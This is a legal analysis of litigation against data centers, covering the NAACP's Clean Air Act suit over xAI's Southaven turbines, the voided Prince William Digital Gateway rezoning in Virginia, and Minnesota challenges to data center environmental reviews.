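The department said the judge had no authority to review its reasons for wanting to end the case. It still gave reasons, citing presidential orders on energy and AI and a declaration by Cameron Stanley, chief digital and AI officer of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Stanley called the continued operation of Grok, xAI's AI model, "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok was one of only three leading proprietary models suitable for critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. He also said it helped U.S. forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the American attack on Iran.

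xAI went further in a brief to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It said that "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function" if the NAACP got its injunction, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

These statements are good evidence that the military uses Grok, but they don't show how much of that use depends on the Southaven turbines. The passages the department quoted don't include a figure for how much computing the military needs. Stanley was partly concerned about future upgrades, which a company could postpone without switching off its current model. xAI also says in its brief that its Southaven facilities support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If so, xAI might be able to keep the military's service running by cutting back other work, although its contracts could make that expensive.

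### Judge Brown's answers

The NAACP replied that the Act gives the right to intervene to the EPA administrator, not to the Justice Department or the administration at large (Society of Environmental Journalists, *EPA Joins DOJ’s Legal Defense of Musk’s xAI*). The department's motion had referred only to "the United States". In July the department told the court that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin also backed the motion. *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) describes this as correcting an apparent mistake.

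The two sides also disagreed about *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a Supreme Court decision on the government's power to dismiss a fraud suit that a whistleblower brings in its name for a share of the money. According to Greenberg Traurig, the NAACP said that case involved a statute with materially different wording. That statute, the False Claims Act, expressly lets the government dismiss such suits, but the Clean Air Act has no similar clause.

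Greenberg Traurig identified another problem for the government. Discretion not to enforce a rule assumes that the rule applies, but the regulators had not required a permit. An informal EPA view that xAI needed no permit might be too weak to block a citizen suit, while a definitive EPA decision could be challenged in court.

Judge Brown did not rule on the motion over the summer. On September 18 the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, treating the lack of a ruling as a "constructive denial". It also asked the appeals court to pause the case. The Fifth Circuit refused, noting that Judge Brown had not yet ruled, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

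The judge ruled on October 19 that the EPA administrator could intervene in the case but could not end it alone. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation of the Clean Air Act" that would allow the administrator to do so, and said she did not share the government's constitutional doubts. She also found the September appeal premature, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

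Her October 30 ruling rejected xAI's direct challenge to citizen suits, including its arguments under Article II and the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's ability to give government power to private parties. On Article II, she relied on the idea that citizen plaintiffs "seek penalties that redress harm to themselves", as Stan quotes her. *Laidlaw* supports that view of penalties, but the case was about standing, and the Justice Department says its reasoning should not extend to the president's powers. A higher court could accept that distinction without overruling *Laidlaw*.

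### The claim against the NAACP and the appeal

The October 19 order gave the government until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part in the case. On that day it filed a crossclaim against the NAACP within the existing case, although Moltzen (2026) reported it as a lawsuit in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. The crossclaim asks the court to declare that the government's right to intervene includes a right to dismiss, and that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States", according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

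Judge Brown had rejected the same argument four days earlier, so the government can hardly expect her to accept it. It probably made the claim to preserve the issue for a higher court. Her October 30 ruling makes the claim even less likely to succeed before her, although it decided xAI's motion and not the government's claim. Earthjustice's case page listed no ruling on the claim as of November 22, 2026.

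The appeal is also unresolved on the public record. The Fifth Circuit had not scheduled oral argument when xAI filed its brief on October 12, and the refusal to pause the case did not decide the appeal. The October 19 order may have weakened the appeal. A party can normally appeal at once when a judge refuses to let it intervene, but Judge Brown has now let the EPA intervene. An appeal of a refusal to dismiss usually has to wait until the case ends.

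If the appeals court reaches the question, the government has some reason for optimism. In another Clean Air Act citizen suit, against ExxonMobil in 2024, eight Fifth Circuit judges joined a dissent that warned about private groups taking over the executive's role. Seven others saw no Article II problem, partly because the federal government supported that suit, whereas it opposes the plaintiffs in the xAI case. Neither group's statement settles the law, and a panel of three judges would normally hear the appeal first.

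### What a government win would mean for citizen suits

Under the government's reading of the Clean Air Act, the government could end any citizen suit brought under the Act by joining before the defendant files an answer, and no court could examine why. An administration that wanted to protect data centers could dismiss the suits against them and let suits against other industries continue. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* calls this authority a potentially powerful new tool under the Clean Air Act and perhaps other statutes. The Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the main hazardous waste law have similar provisions, as the Justice Department noted.

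Citizen suits would still be possible, but companies facing them would have a strong reason to ask the federal government for help. Nonprofit groups would also have to consider whether to spend years preparing a case that the government could quickly end.

A constitutional ruling could limit citizen suits more, since it might stop citizens from seeking penalties even when the government had no objection. Plaintiffs might then ask only for injunctions, which are closer to the personal remedies the department accepts. Richard Lazarus, an environmental law scholar, told Fortune (2026) that the current Supreme Court is closer to Scalia's views than it was in his lifetime. Greenberg Traurig nevertheless thinks a narrow ruling on the Act's wording is more likely than a broad constitutional one.

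Most of the lawsuits against data centers would survive either outcome. Challenges to a rezoning or a state environmental review are brought under state law, and neighbors could still bring nuisance claims. A government win would matter most where a company generates its own power and the state regulator supports it, as in Southaven.

The EPA could also help xAI in a more conventional way, by suing the company and settling on easy terms. Courts give the government wide latitude in such cases, and some have held that an EPA settlement can end a citizen suit already under way. But the EPA would have to accuse xAI of a violation, which the administration has so far avoided.

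### The injunction request

On May 6, 2026, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction that would stop the turbines until xAI had permits and proper pollution controls. Judge Brown scheduled a hearing for August 24, but it apparently did not take place then, because xAI wrote in an October brief that the hearing was still "looming" when the government appealed in September. xAI also wrote that the judge intended to press ahead with proceedings in October. Earthjustice's case page listed no decision on the injunction as of November 22.

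The October 30 ruling helps the NAACP show likely success, the first part of the *Winter* test, because it removed xAI's main legal defense. Irreparable harm is more contested. The NAACP's public health expert says that even short-term increases in this kind of pollution are associated with more hospital admissions for heart failure, stroke and respiratory disease. Members describe smaller changes to their lives. One likes to sit in his garage in the fresh air but keeps the door closed, and a nurse who lived nearby has moved away.

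xAI replies that the area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that its monitoring data and modeling show the turbines will not change that. This does not fully answer the NAACP, which argues that extra pollution adds to people's risk even when the air meets the standards. Both sides could be right about the air. The NAACP's difficulty is that a small increase in risk across a large population is easier to demonstrate than likely harm to a particular member. It does have a helpful precedent in *Sierra Club v. Franklin County Power* (2008), where a federal appeals court found irreparable harm because a violation would have led to looser emission limits.

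On the balance of hardships, xAI says a shutdown would cost it billions of dollars and affect hundreds of millions of people who use Grok and other AI models. The NAACP answers that pollution controls are an ordinary cost of doing business and that xAI chose to build without a permit. A judge is less likely to sympathize with a company that created its own emergency, although xAI can say the state told it to go ahead.

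The national security argument bears most on the public interest, and *Winter*, the Navy sonar case, gives it substantial support. But the Navy was the defendant in that case, and the order directly restricted its exercises. Here the military is one customer of a private company, and the claimed harm is to people rather than marine mammals. For the comparison to be persuasive, the government would need to show that shutting down the turbines would stop military work.

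The NAACP has asked for a full shutdown, which would end the pollution at once but would also reduce xAI's computing the most. If the first 27 turbines stopped for three months, xAI would lose about 124 megawatt-years of electricity, and more if the order covered the turbines it added later. The loss might not last much longer than three months, because xAI expects to finish its permanent plant early in 2027, according to DeSoto County News.

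Judge Brown could instead order xAI to install pollution controls by a set date or shut down the turbines that lack them. In the spring, 19 of the 33 turbines lacked proper controls. Buying and installing the equipment could take longer than finishing the permanent plant, which would make the deadline a retirement date in practice. xAI says that a state order already sets a retirement date for each turbine and that it has removed nearly a dozen. A federal order with the same dates would still help the NAACP, which could ask the judge to enforce it. Only the state can be relied on to enforce the state order, and the state supports xAI.

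If the judge issues no order, the turbines can run until xAI retires them or the case ends. The argument against an order gets stronger as the retirement dates approach, so xAI benefits from delay even if it eventually loses.

A deadline seems the most defensible choice based on what is now public. It would reduce the pollution without relying on either side's account of what Grok needs. But it would not give xAI the permits the Act requires, so the NAACP could reasonably object that the company was still getting an exemption.

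### What the penalties could cost xAI

The NAACP is also asking for civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation that lasted a year would therefore cost at most $45.4 million. The total depends heavily on how the court counts:

| Way of counting | Maximum for one year | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One violation for the whole plant | $45.4 million | 0.2% |
| One for each of the three sets of rules the NAACP says xAI broke | $136 million | 0.7% |
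| One for each of the first 27 turbines | $1.23 billion | 6.1% |

The Associated Press' *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026) gives the $20 billion as the cost of one data center, but Mississippi's governor used the same figure for xAI's investment in data centers across the state. If the figure covers more than one data center, the site the turbines power cost less than $20 billion, and the penalty would be a larger share of its cost.

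Counting every turbine separately probably overestimates the penalty, because one air permit can cover a whole plant. The $1.23 billion figure also assumes that all 27 turbines were in violation for a full year, but nine of them arrived only late in 2025. If the court counts a single violation, the $45.4 million penalty would be a minor expense for xAI, about one cent per kilowatt-hour over a year of full output from 495 MW of turbines.

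Even these maximums may overstate what xAI would pay. The Clean Air Act requires judges to consider the seriousness and length of the violation, the company's size, its record, its good faith and what it gained by not complying. Courts often impose less than the maximum because some of these factors usually favor the defendant. xAI's best argument for a reduction is the state regulator's letter.

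Other factors favor a large penalty. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so it would have difficulty claiming that a fine of this size would ruin the company. It also gained at least four months of power by not waiting for a permit. If those months were worth hundreds of millions of dollars to xAI, a penalty for one violation would leave it with most of the gain.

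## Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia: a rezoning voided over public notice

xAI kept its turbines running while the NAACP's lawsuit went on. In Prince William County, Virginia, neighbors sued over a larger project before it broke ground, and nobody ever built it. The Prince William Digital Gateway was to put as many as 37 data centers on mostly rural land beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. On March 31, 2026, the Virginia Court of Appeals ruled that the county had not properly advertised the hearing at which it rezoned the site. Judge Stuart Raphael (2026), in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the rezonings had never been valid. By early July both developers had given up.

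### The project and the 2023 vote

The planning area near Gainesville covered about 2,100 acres. The county approved three rezonings within it, totaling 1,760 acres and allowing 22.2 million square feet of floor space. Compass Datacenters, whose backers include the investment firm Brookfield, wanted the largest tract. QTS, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, wanted the land north and south of that tract.

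The project began in late 2020, when landowners who hoped to sell to data center developers approached members of the county board, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026). In November 2022 the board amended its comprehensive plan, the county's long-term guide to land use, to make room for data centers in the area. Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board, has said the project was part of an effort to rely less on residential property taxes. The county expected about $65 million from data centers in its fiscal 2020 budget and about $550 million in its fiscal 2027 budget. Opponents objected to big buildings, substations and transmission lines beside a Civil War battlefield.

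The developers still needed three rezonings. In November 2023 the county's planning commission recommended against all of them. So did the county staff, partly because the developers had not submitted building footprints. The board opened its hearing on December 12 and adjourned 27 hours later, after more than 17 hours of public comment. During the night the developers revised their proffers, which are conditions that a developer offers and the county writes into the zoning. The staff told the board that they had not had time to vet the revisions thoroughly.

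A motion to deny the rezonings failed on a 4–4 tie. A motion to approve them then passed 4–3, with one abstention. Wheeler, whose term ended that month, cast the deciding vote.

### How much power, and for whom

Estimates of the project's power draw differ by a factor of five. The developers planned 1.7 GW in 34 buildings, according to Bisnow's *Developer Abandons Massive Virginia Data Center Plan After Court Ruling*. *QTS walks away from 2,100-acre Digital Gateway project in Northern Virgina* (w.media, 2026) gave a maximum of 5 GW. An official at the Piedmont Environmental Council, which opposed the project, estimated 3 to 6 GW. The American Battlefield Trust, one of the plaintiffs, estimated up to 9 GW. That would be nearly double the current load of all data centers in Northern Virginia, which Tom's Hardware's *Virginia voter support for new data centers collapses to 35 percent* puts at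 more than 4.9 GW.

The high figures are probably for the most power the site could ever draw, and opponents had a reason to stress the worst case. The 1.7 GW figure is the safest to use, although it is also based on buildings whose footprints the county had never seen. Even that is more than three times the capacity of xAI's first 27 turbines in Southaven.

It is unclear whether any of this would have been frontier compute. No AI company appears as a tenant in the court's opinion, Compass's exit statement or Reuters' report on QTS's exit. QTS and Compass build data centers for other companies to use, so the customers could have been AI developers, ordinary cloud services or both. The capacity would also have arrived slowly. One neighbor testified that he expected construction to take 10 to 15 years, and building 1.7 GW evenly over that period would add 113 to 170 MW a year.

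### Three advertisements, none of them good enough

Virginia law at the time required the county to advertise the hearing at least twice in a local newspaper. The first advertisement could appear no more than 14 days before the vote, and at least six days had to pass between the two. Each had to include the full text of the proposed ordinance or the location where readers could examine it. The county's zoning code also required the hearing to take place at least five days after the second advertisement.

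The county planned to run its advertisements in The Washington Post on November 28 and December 5, which would have met all the deadlines. On November 20 the board's clerk emailed the newspaper the text and dates. The Post quoted a price of $7,509.48, warned that saved advertisements do not run until the customer submits them, and asked for confirmation by 3 p.m. the next day. The clerk did not reply, and no advertisement ran on November 28.

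The county kept the hearing date and ran three advertisements in December instead:

| Date of advertisement | Days after December 2 | Days before the hearing | Draft ordinances available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2 | – | 10 | No |
| December 5 | 3 | 7 | No |
| December 9 | 7 | 3 | Yes |

The December 5 advertisement ran too soon after the first to qualify as the second, and the December 9 advertisement ran too close to the hearing. Once the first advertisement was delayed until December 2, no date for the second could satisfy both rules, which required it to run no earlier than December 8 and no later than December 7.

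The missing documents were a separate defect. The advertisements directed readers to the clerk's office, but the clerk did not receive the draft ordinances until December 7. When Kara Klaas, a resident, brought the newspaper advertisement to the office on December 4 and asked to see the drafts, staff told her to come back on the 7th.

The county would probably have lost even if the advertisement had been confirmed, although Bloomberg Law's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) blames that error. The clerk received the draft ordinances in the agenda package for the December 12 meeting. If the advertisements had run on November 28 and December 5 as planned, both would still have referred to documents that were unavailable to read. The county argued in court that this was lawful, which suggests that it was a regular practice rather than a mistake.

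### What the Court of Appeals decided

Two groups sued within the 30 days that Virginia allows. The Oak Valley Homeowners Association and 11 other landowners brought one case, and the American Battlefield Trust and local residents brought the other, according to WTOP's *Digital Gateway data center project dies after final developer withdraws appeal*. Two judges of the same county court disagreed about who was at fault for the missed advertisement. Judge Tracy Hudson dismissed the Battlefield Trust's case in October 2024, reasoning that the newspaper had failed to publish a proper request. Judge Kimberly Irving held a five-day trial in the Oak Valley case, blamed the county, and voided all three rezonings in August 2025. The Court of Appeals considered the cases together and sided with Irving.

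Since 2022, Virginia law has excused a county that submits "a correct and timely notice request" if the newspaper then fails to publish it. The county and the developers argued that it did not matter who was at fault, but the court held that a newspaper "fails" to publish only if it makes some mistake. The Post had told the clerk in writing what she still had to do. The county had asked the Post for an affidavit accepting responsibility, and the Post declined.

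**Residents who attended.** The law also says that people who knew about a hearing, or took part in it, cannot complain that they never received "written notice". The county argued that this barred anyone who had spoken on December 12. The court read the provision as covering only the individual letters a county must send to affected and adjacent landowners. Newspaper advertising protects the public at large, so one resident's attendance cannot excuse a failure to inform everyone else. The court also worried that the county's argument might excuse a county that did not advertise at all.

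The attendance question decided at least one rezoning. Stephanie Chartrand, the only plaintiff with standing to challenge the southern tract's rezoning, had spoken at the hearing. If the court had accepted the county's reading, QTS would probably have kept its zoning for 3.7 million square feet.

**Standing.** In Virginia, a neighbor who challenges a rezoning must own or occupy property close to the site and face a particular harm that the general public does not. Judge Irving had treated the Digital Gateway as a single area, so that anyone near one edge could challenge all of it. The Court of Appeals rejected that approach because the board had passed three separate ordinances, and it looked for a plaintiff with standing against each:

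| Rezoning | Developer | Floor space (million sq ft) | Plaintiffs with standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Compass | 11.5 | Seven, one of them 130 feet away |
| Digital Gateway North | QTS | 7.0 | Jose Medina, about 1,300 feet away |
| Digital Gateway South | QTS | 3.7 | Stephanie Chartrand, 986 feet away |

The harms concerned the plaintiffs' homes and animals. Medina feared for the value of his property and for his two polo horses, which are sensitive to noise. Another plaintiff kept 25 beehives. The developers had promised to limit noise at neighboring homes to 60 decibels by day and 55 at night, but their own presentation to the board listed woodland noise at about 15 decibels. The law firm Williams Mullen, in *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), told developers to assume that opponents of large rezonings can establish standing. That seems right for a site with so many neighbors,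 but standing depended on a single person for each of the northern and southern tracts.

The court declared the ordinances void *ab initio*, meaning they never had legal force. Virginia courts hold that a county has no power to pass a zoning ordinance without advertising it properly, however thoroughly the board debates it afterward. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to prove that better advertisements would have changed the vote or that the defects had harmed them personally.

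This rule is harsh. More than 400 people testified, so it is hard to believe that many interested residents missed the hearing because two advertisements ran three days apart. Judge Raphael acknowledged that missing a deadline by one day could undo months of work, but said the legislature had chosen exact rules over a test of reasonable notice. The missing documents are a better justification for the result, because residents had five days to read the proposed law for one of the largest data center developments in the world.

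The same residents had lost an earlier suit against the 2022 plan amendment. They had argued that board members must "listen to and consider" what people say at a public hearing, but the Court of Appeals held in July 2025 that state law imposes no such duty.

### Virginia's notice rule since 2023

The legislature has since loosened the timing rules. In 2024 it dropped the six-day gap between advertisements, so a county needed only to run two, the first no more than 28 days before the meeting and the second at least seven days before. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend and reenact § 15.2-2204* (2025) cut the seven days to five. The bill's text shows that the six-day gap was already gone, although Williams Mullen credits the 2025 act with ending it. The governor signed the act in March 2025, five months before Judge Irving's ruling, so it can't have been a response to it.

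The advertisements of December 2 and December 5, 2023, would meet today's deadlines, but they would still be defective because the current Code of Virginia's *Advertisement of plans, ordinances, etc* still requires advertisements to say where people can examine the proposal. In November 2024, Prince William County rewrote its zoning code to match the state's rules, removing the extra five-day requirement that the county had failed to meet. A county that waits for its agenda package before releasing a draft ordinance still risks a legal challenge over public notice.

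### The county and the developers withdraw

The county board voted unanimously on April 14, 2026, not to appeal, according to Development Docket (2026). By then it had spent about $1.7 million on the project.

Compass left the project on April 29. Compass Datacenters' *Statement Regarding Digital Gateway Project* (2026) quotes its president as saying that "recent legal actions and compounding regulatory hurdles" had closed off any viable path. QTS asked the Virginia Supreme Court to hear the case, then withdrew its petition on July 2 and ended the project. Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026) reported that the company planned a "responsible wind-down". The Supreme Court never ruled on the notice questions, so the Court of Appeals' opinion stands as precedent for other Virginia rezonings.

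### Why nobody asked for a second vote

On paper, the county could have fixed the problem within weeks by advertising a new hearing, putting the draft ordinances on the clerk's counter and voting again. The court had not said that data centers were unsuitable for the land, and the 2022 plan amendment was still in place. Even the Oak Valley association urged the county to restart the process lawfully "if pursued at all", as Andrews (2026) reported in *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project*.

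The most likely reason is that the developers no longer had the votes. They had won in 2023 with four votes out of eight, including Wheeler's. Bisnow reports that the board now has more opponents of data centers than it had then. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation, which supported the plaintiffs in court, told Northern Virginia Magazine that voters had removed the board members who supported the project and that a new board would not have approved it. But one supporter, Victor Angry, who made the motion to approve the rezonings, was still a supervisor in April 2026.

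A later decision supports Merritt's view of the board. On July 7, five days after QTS withdrew, the supervisors refused to amend the comprehensive plan for another data center campus, according to Potomac Local News' *Prince William Board Rejects Dulles South Data Center Proposal in Gainesville* (2026). That proposal was for a different site and had different merits, but a developer deciding whether to reapply would have taken note. QTS's strategy also fits this explanation, because a win at the Supreme Court would have restored the 2023 approvals without a vote by the new board.

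The board had a real chance to correct the defect on the day of the hearing. The day before, a lawyer for some of the opponents had written to the board about the faulty advertising and threatened to sue. Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given proper notice, but the board rejected his motion 5–3. Proper notice would have delayed the hearing until the last week of December at the earliest, or into the next board's term. Supervisor Yesli Vega suggested during the meeting that her colleagues were rushing so that Wheeler could vote. The developers later argued that a one-year deadline had prevented any delay, but the court found that their own revised applications had restarted that period.

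Time was a lesser obstacle. Compass's plan depended on sales contracts with more than 90 property owners who had been waiting since 2022, according to Potomac Local News' *Compass Drops Appeal on Digital Gateway*. A new application would have required them to wait longer, with a good chance of another lawsuit.

The expected return may have mattered more to the developers than the cost of a new hearing. Democrats in the state senate were trying to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that costs Virginia nearly $2 billion a year, and Bloomberg reported that the dispute had figured in Compass's decision, according to Quartz (2026). The cost of a hearing is very unlikely to have mattered, since the developers had already spent tens of millions of dollars on a project that QTS valued at tens of billions.

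Merritt credits public opposition with killing the project. The election does explain why the developers could not recover from the ruling, but it probably would not have stopped them on its own. Without the lawsuits, the 2023 rezonings would have remained in force, and the new board would have had to take away zoning the developers already held, which is much harder to defend in court than turning down a new request.

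### No announced replacement

Neither developer has publicly linked a new site to the loss of this one. Compass did not mention other locations in its exit statement. When QTS withdrew, it cited its investments elsewhere in Virginia, including $5 billion in the central part of the state, as evidence of its commitment to Virginia, according to Reuters' *Blackstone's QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026). QTS may have planned that spending regardless of what happened in Prince William County.

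The Digital Gateway project is therefore abandoned, but no one can say how much computing capacity the world lost, because both companies build elsewhere and a customer that wanted space near Gainesville could have rented it somewhere else without a public announcement.

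## Minnesota: one group's suits over environmental review

The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA), a nonprofit, has challenged the environmental studies that cities complete before they approve a data center. It brought challenges against six cities between August 2025 and February 2026, usually arguing that the city had studied a vaguely described development despite having good reason to expect a data center. By early December 2026, MCEA had won in one city, settled in another, lost in a third and dropped its suit in a fourth. The other two disputes were still open.

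MCEA's arguments changed little from city to city. The results differ mainly because some projects were close to construction when a judge considered them and others had barely been planned. *Legal updates on MCEA's data center cases* (Anderson, 2026) describes all six cases as they stood in May. Anderson is a supervising attorney at MCEA, so this is the plaintiff's account. The last column of the table adds later events.

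| City | What the city studied | Reported power | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine Island | Up to 3 million sq ft, "light industrial" or "technology center" | Up to 2,700 MW | Settled in October 2026; new state-supervised review |
| Hermantown | 1.8 million sq ft, "light industrial" | At least 700 MW | City approved the project on October 30, 2026; three suits pending |
| Monticello | 3 million sq ft data center or 5 million sq ft "light industrial" | Not given | Court hearing set for December 1, 2026; city vote likely December 17 |
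| Faribault | 500,000 sq ft data center | Not given | MCEA won on June 8, 2026; city must decide again |
| Lakeville | 1.3 million sq ft, "light industrial" | Not given | Court dismissed the suit in May 2026 |
| North Mankato | A development, with no mention of data centers | Not given | MCEA dropped the suit |

### The areawide review

Minnesota's Environmental Policy Act of 1973 is a "little NEPA" statute, under which a city's approval of a large project can require an environmental impact statement (EIS). An EIS describes one project in detail, compares it with alternatives and sets out ways to reduce the harm. If it is unclear whether a project needs an EIS, the city can first prepare a shorter environmental assessment worksheet (EAW), then decide based on the worksheet and the public's comments.

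In 1988 the state's Environmental Quality Board added another option, the Alternative Urban Areawide Review (AUAR). In an AUAR, the city studies a piece of land instead of a single project. It describes one or more scenarios for what developers might build there, estimates the effects and adopts a plan to limit them. A city can do this before anyone has designed a building, which makes sense for an industrial park with no tenants yet. Under state law, an AUAR is still supposed to cover the same issues as an EIS. If the land includes what the state's rules call a "large specific project", the city must follow extra procedures.

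MCEA accuses the cities of using a study meant for unplanned land to cover a project they already knew about. It also argues that the AUARs did not properly examine a large data center's water use, greenhouse gases, noise and light, and lacked plans that would deal with those effects.

Cities' reasons for choosing the words "light industrial" are partly a matter of inference. The label let a city finish its study while the developer kept its customer's name secret. It also meant the city didn't have to estimate the power and water needs of a facility whose design it might not have seen. A finished study helps the developer because state law forbids construction and final permits until environmental review is complete. The city itself decides when the review is complete, and the developer can then apply for permits even if someone has sued over the study.

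A city preparing land for industry may also have a more innocent reason not to write its study around one prospect, since companies look at many sites and build on few. Lakeville and North Mankato partly support this explanation, because the data centers that MCEA expected there never reached the permit stage. It fits Pine Island much less well.

### Pine Island: refused in December, granted in May

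Project Skyway would put at least 100 acres of data center on a 482-acre site in Pine Island, a small city in southeastern Minnesota. The city approved its AUAR in September 2025. MCEA sued the city and the developer, Ryan Companies, a month later.

MCEA then obtained some of the city's files under the state's public records law. In November 2024 the city administrator had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Ryan, which was acting for an unnamed client. Talking points that Ryan sent the city in February 2025 described a campus for "a single client", an American company in the Fortune 200. Emails from May 2025 discussed the client's approval of the draft AUAR before the public could comment on it. Yet the city's published documents referred to a time "when a specific tenant(s) are identified". Google's name became public on February 24, 2026, five months after the city had finished the study.

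MCEA first asked for a temporary restraining order in December 2025, when it thought site work was beginning. Judge Patrick Biren denied the request on December 29, mostly because of timing, in Goodhue County District Court's *Order and Memorandum Denying Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Ryan's lawyer had told him that the company would take no more soil samples until the spring thaw and would not start building before July 2026, so Biren considered the harm speculative. He added that MCEA could ask again if the facts changed.

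It did, and on May 22, 2026 he ordered Ryan to stop all construction and preparatory work in the study area. Goodhue County District Court's *Order and Memorandum Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) also denied a request by the city and Ryan to decide the case in their favor without a trial. Minnesota judges ask whether the plaintiff faces irreparable harm and then weigh five factors. Judge Biren's answers moved as follows:

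| Question | December 29, 2025 | May 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does MCEA face irreparable harm? | No | Yes |
| Past relationship between the parties | Neutral | Neutral |
| Which side would suffer more | Favors the developer | Favors MCEA |
| Which side is likely to win | Neutral | Favors MCEA |
| Public policy | Neutral | Favors MCEA |
| Burden on the court | Neutral | Favors MCEA |

Ryan still planned to start construction in July 2026, which was now less than six weeks away, and the city had issued a conditional use permit. If construction began, MCEA's challenge would become moot, and the group would lose its chance of a ruling on the study.

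The judge also had much more evidence in May than in December, when he had found too little to predict a winner. He now had the nondisclosure agreement, the talking points and the emails, all of which suggested that Project Skyway had been a large, specific project from the start. He also noted that the AUAR gave only a dictionary-style description of a data center and did not describe this one. MCEA pointed out that the AUAR's noise plan listed measures "that may be considered", although the state's rules call for measures that "will be imposed".

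A dispute over public records also helped MCEA. Some emails the city released linked to documents that MCEA could not open. The city said it did not have to supply them because Stantec, a firm working with Ryan, maintained the links. Judge Biren assumed for the time being that MCEA was entitled to more records, since the city had never given the written explanation the law requires for a refusal. He counted the possible loss of this evidence as irreparable harm. He also relied on the city's conduct in setting the bond at $2,000, the lowest amount allowed, instead of the $5 million Ryan wanted.

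That part of the reasoning may not help plaintiffs elsewhere. If a city answers records requests fully, the next judge would have one less reason to halt construction and a better reason to require a larger bond.

Judge Biren found "a showing of possible success on the merits" and called the bar at this stage low, but Anderson describes him as finding that MCEA was likely to succeed. The federal *Winter* test requires likely success and would have been harder to meet. The judge did not decide that the AUAR was unlawful. To win the whole case, MCEA would have had to prove that the evidence did not support the city's decision, so either side could have lost at a final ruling.

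### What the halt cost, and the settlement

Ryan estimated that delay would cost it $5 million or more. Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota* puts the project's price at $1 billion, so the estimate is about 0.5 percent of that. Ryan was asking for a $5 million bond, so it had no reason to underestimate. But the figure covers only Ryan's costs, and Google could lose far more if its computers come online late.

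The $1 billion probably pays for only a first stage, because spread over 2,700 MW it would come to about $370,000 per megawatt, far too little to build a data center. Google was to be the site's first tenant. MCEA's *Court Rules Environmental Review in Faribault, Minn. Data Center Case Failed* (2026) puts the planned Pine Island building at 250,000 to 300,000 square feet, at most a tenth of the floor space the AUAR covered. If power use is proportional to floor space, the order immediately held up roughly 225 to 270 MW. The rest of the 2,700 MW would have come later anyway.

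On October 28, 2026, before the case reached a final ruling, the Pine Island City Council unanimously approved a settlement, according to MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026). The settlement requires Ryan and Google to give the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency a detailed analysis of the project's water and energy use, noise and light. They must also write a plan to reduce those effects and release it for public comment. Nobody can build the project until both the city and the agency approve the plan.

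MCEA arguably got more this way than it would have from a verdict. A court that finds a study inadequate usually orders a new one, and the same city would probably have done it. Instead, for the first time in Minnesota, a state agency will supervise the review of a data center, and the agency can withhold its approval.

Ryan benefited too, because its existing city approvals remain in force. Unlike the Digital Gateway developers, it does not need a new zoning vote, only the city's consent to the mitigation plan. A senior vice president of the company called the settlement "a clear path forward". For now, then, the Pine Island project is only delayed. By early December it was five months past its planned start.

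MPR News reported in October that the settlement had ended the litigation over the Pine Island project among the city, Ryan and MCEA. On December 1, it wrote that environmental groups were still fighting the project in court. The October report is more detailed, so it is the better evidence unless another group has sued.

### What the court ordered in Faribault

Archer Datacenters wants to build six data center buildings on about 84 acres in Faribault. The city reviewed the project using an Environmental Assessment Worksheet (EAW) and decided in August 2025 that it did not need an environmental impact statement (EIS). Challenges to that kind of decision go straight to the Minnesota Court of Appeals, while cases over an Alternative Urban Areawide Review (AUAR) start in county trial courts.

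On June 8, 2026, the court ruled for MCEA on every main point. It found too little evidence for the city's conclusions on air quality and noise. It also said it was "left to guess" how the city had considered the combined effects of the project and other developments, according to Bench & Bar of Minnesota (2026), the state bar association's magazine.

The most striking defect was in the greenhouse gas estimate. Projected emissions fell by 98 percent between the draft worksheet and the final one, and the city did not explain why. MCEA says the city admitted during the case that the low estimate assumed the data center would use no more electricity than a typical warehouse. MCEA believes the project could use as much energy each day as the city of St. Cloud.

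Reports differ on what has to happen next. Hoodline's *Judges Hit Pause on Faribault Mega Data Center, Order Full Environmental Probe* (2026) gave readers the impression that the court had required a full study. It had not. The court sent the matter back to the city with a choice, which Climate Litigation Database's *In re Approving the Findings of Fact and Record of Decision* sets out most precisely:

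- The city can order an EIS that supplies the missing information.
- It can instead postpone its decision, by up to 30 days or for another agreed period, and get the information that way.

If the city postpones, it must then decide again whether the project needs an EIS, and it can still decide against one if the new evidence supports that. An Archer spokesperson said the company did not believe an EIS would be warranted but accepted that the city needed more definite information (MPR News' *Appeals court rules against Faribault*). Bench & Bar's September account mentioned no new decision by the city.

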